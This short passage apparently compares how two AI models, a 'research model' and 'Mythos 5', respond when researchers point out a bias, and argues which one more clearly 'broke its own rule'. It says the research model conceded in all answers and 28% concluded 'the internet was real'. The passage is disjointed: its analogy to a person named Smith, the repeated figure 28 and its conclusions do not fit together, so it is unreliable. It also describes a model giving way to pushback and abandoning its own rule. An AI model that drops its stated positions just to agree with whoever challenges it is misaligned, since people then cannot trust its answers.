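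A better fit did not settle what Smith meant either, because she would take back her answer of 28. The research model did something similar when the researchers pointed out its bias. All of its answers conceded the point at least in part, and 28% went on to conclude that the internet was real. Mythos 5 was much less willing to concede anything. The case that the research model broke its own rule is therefore better than the case that Mythos 5 did, although the two did much the same thing.
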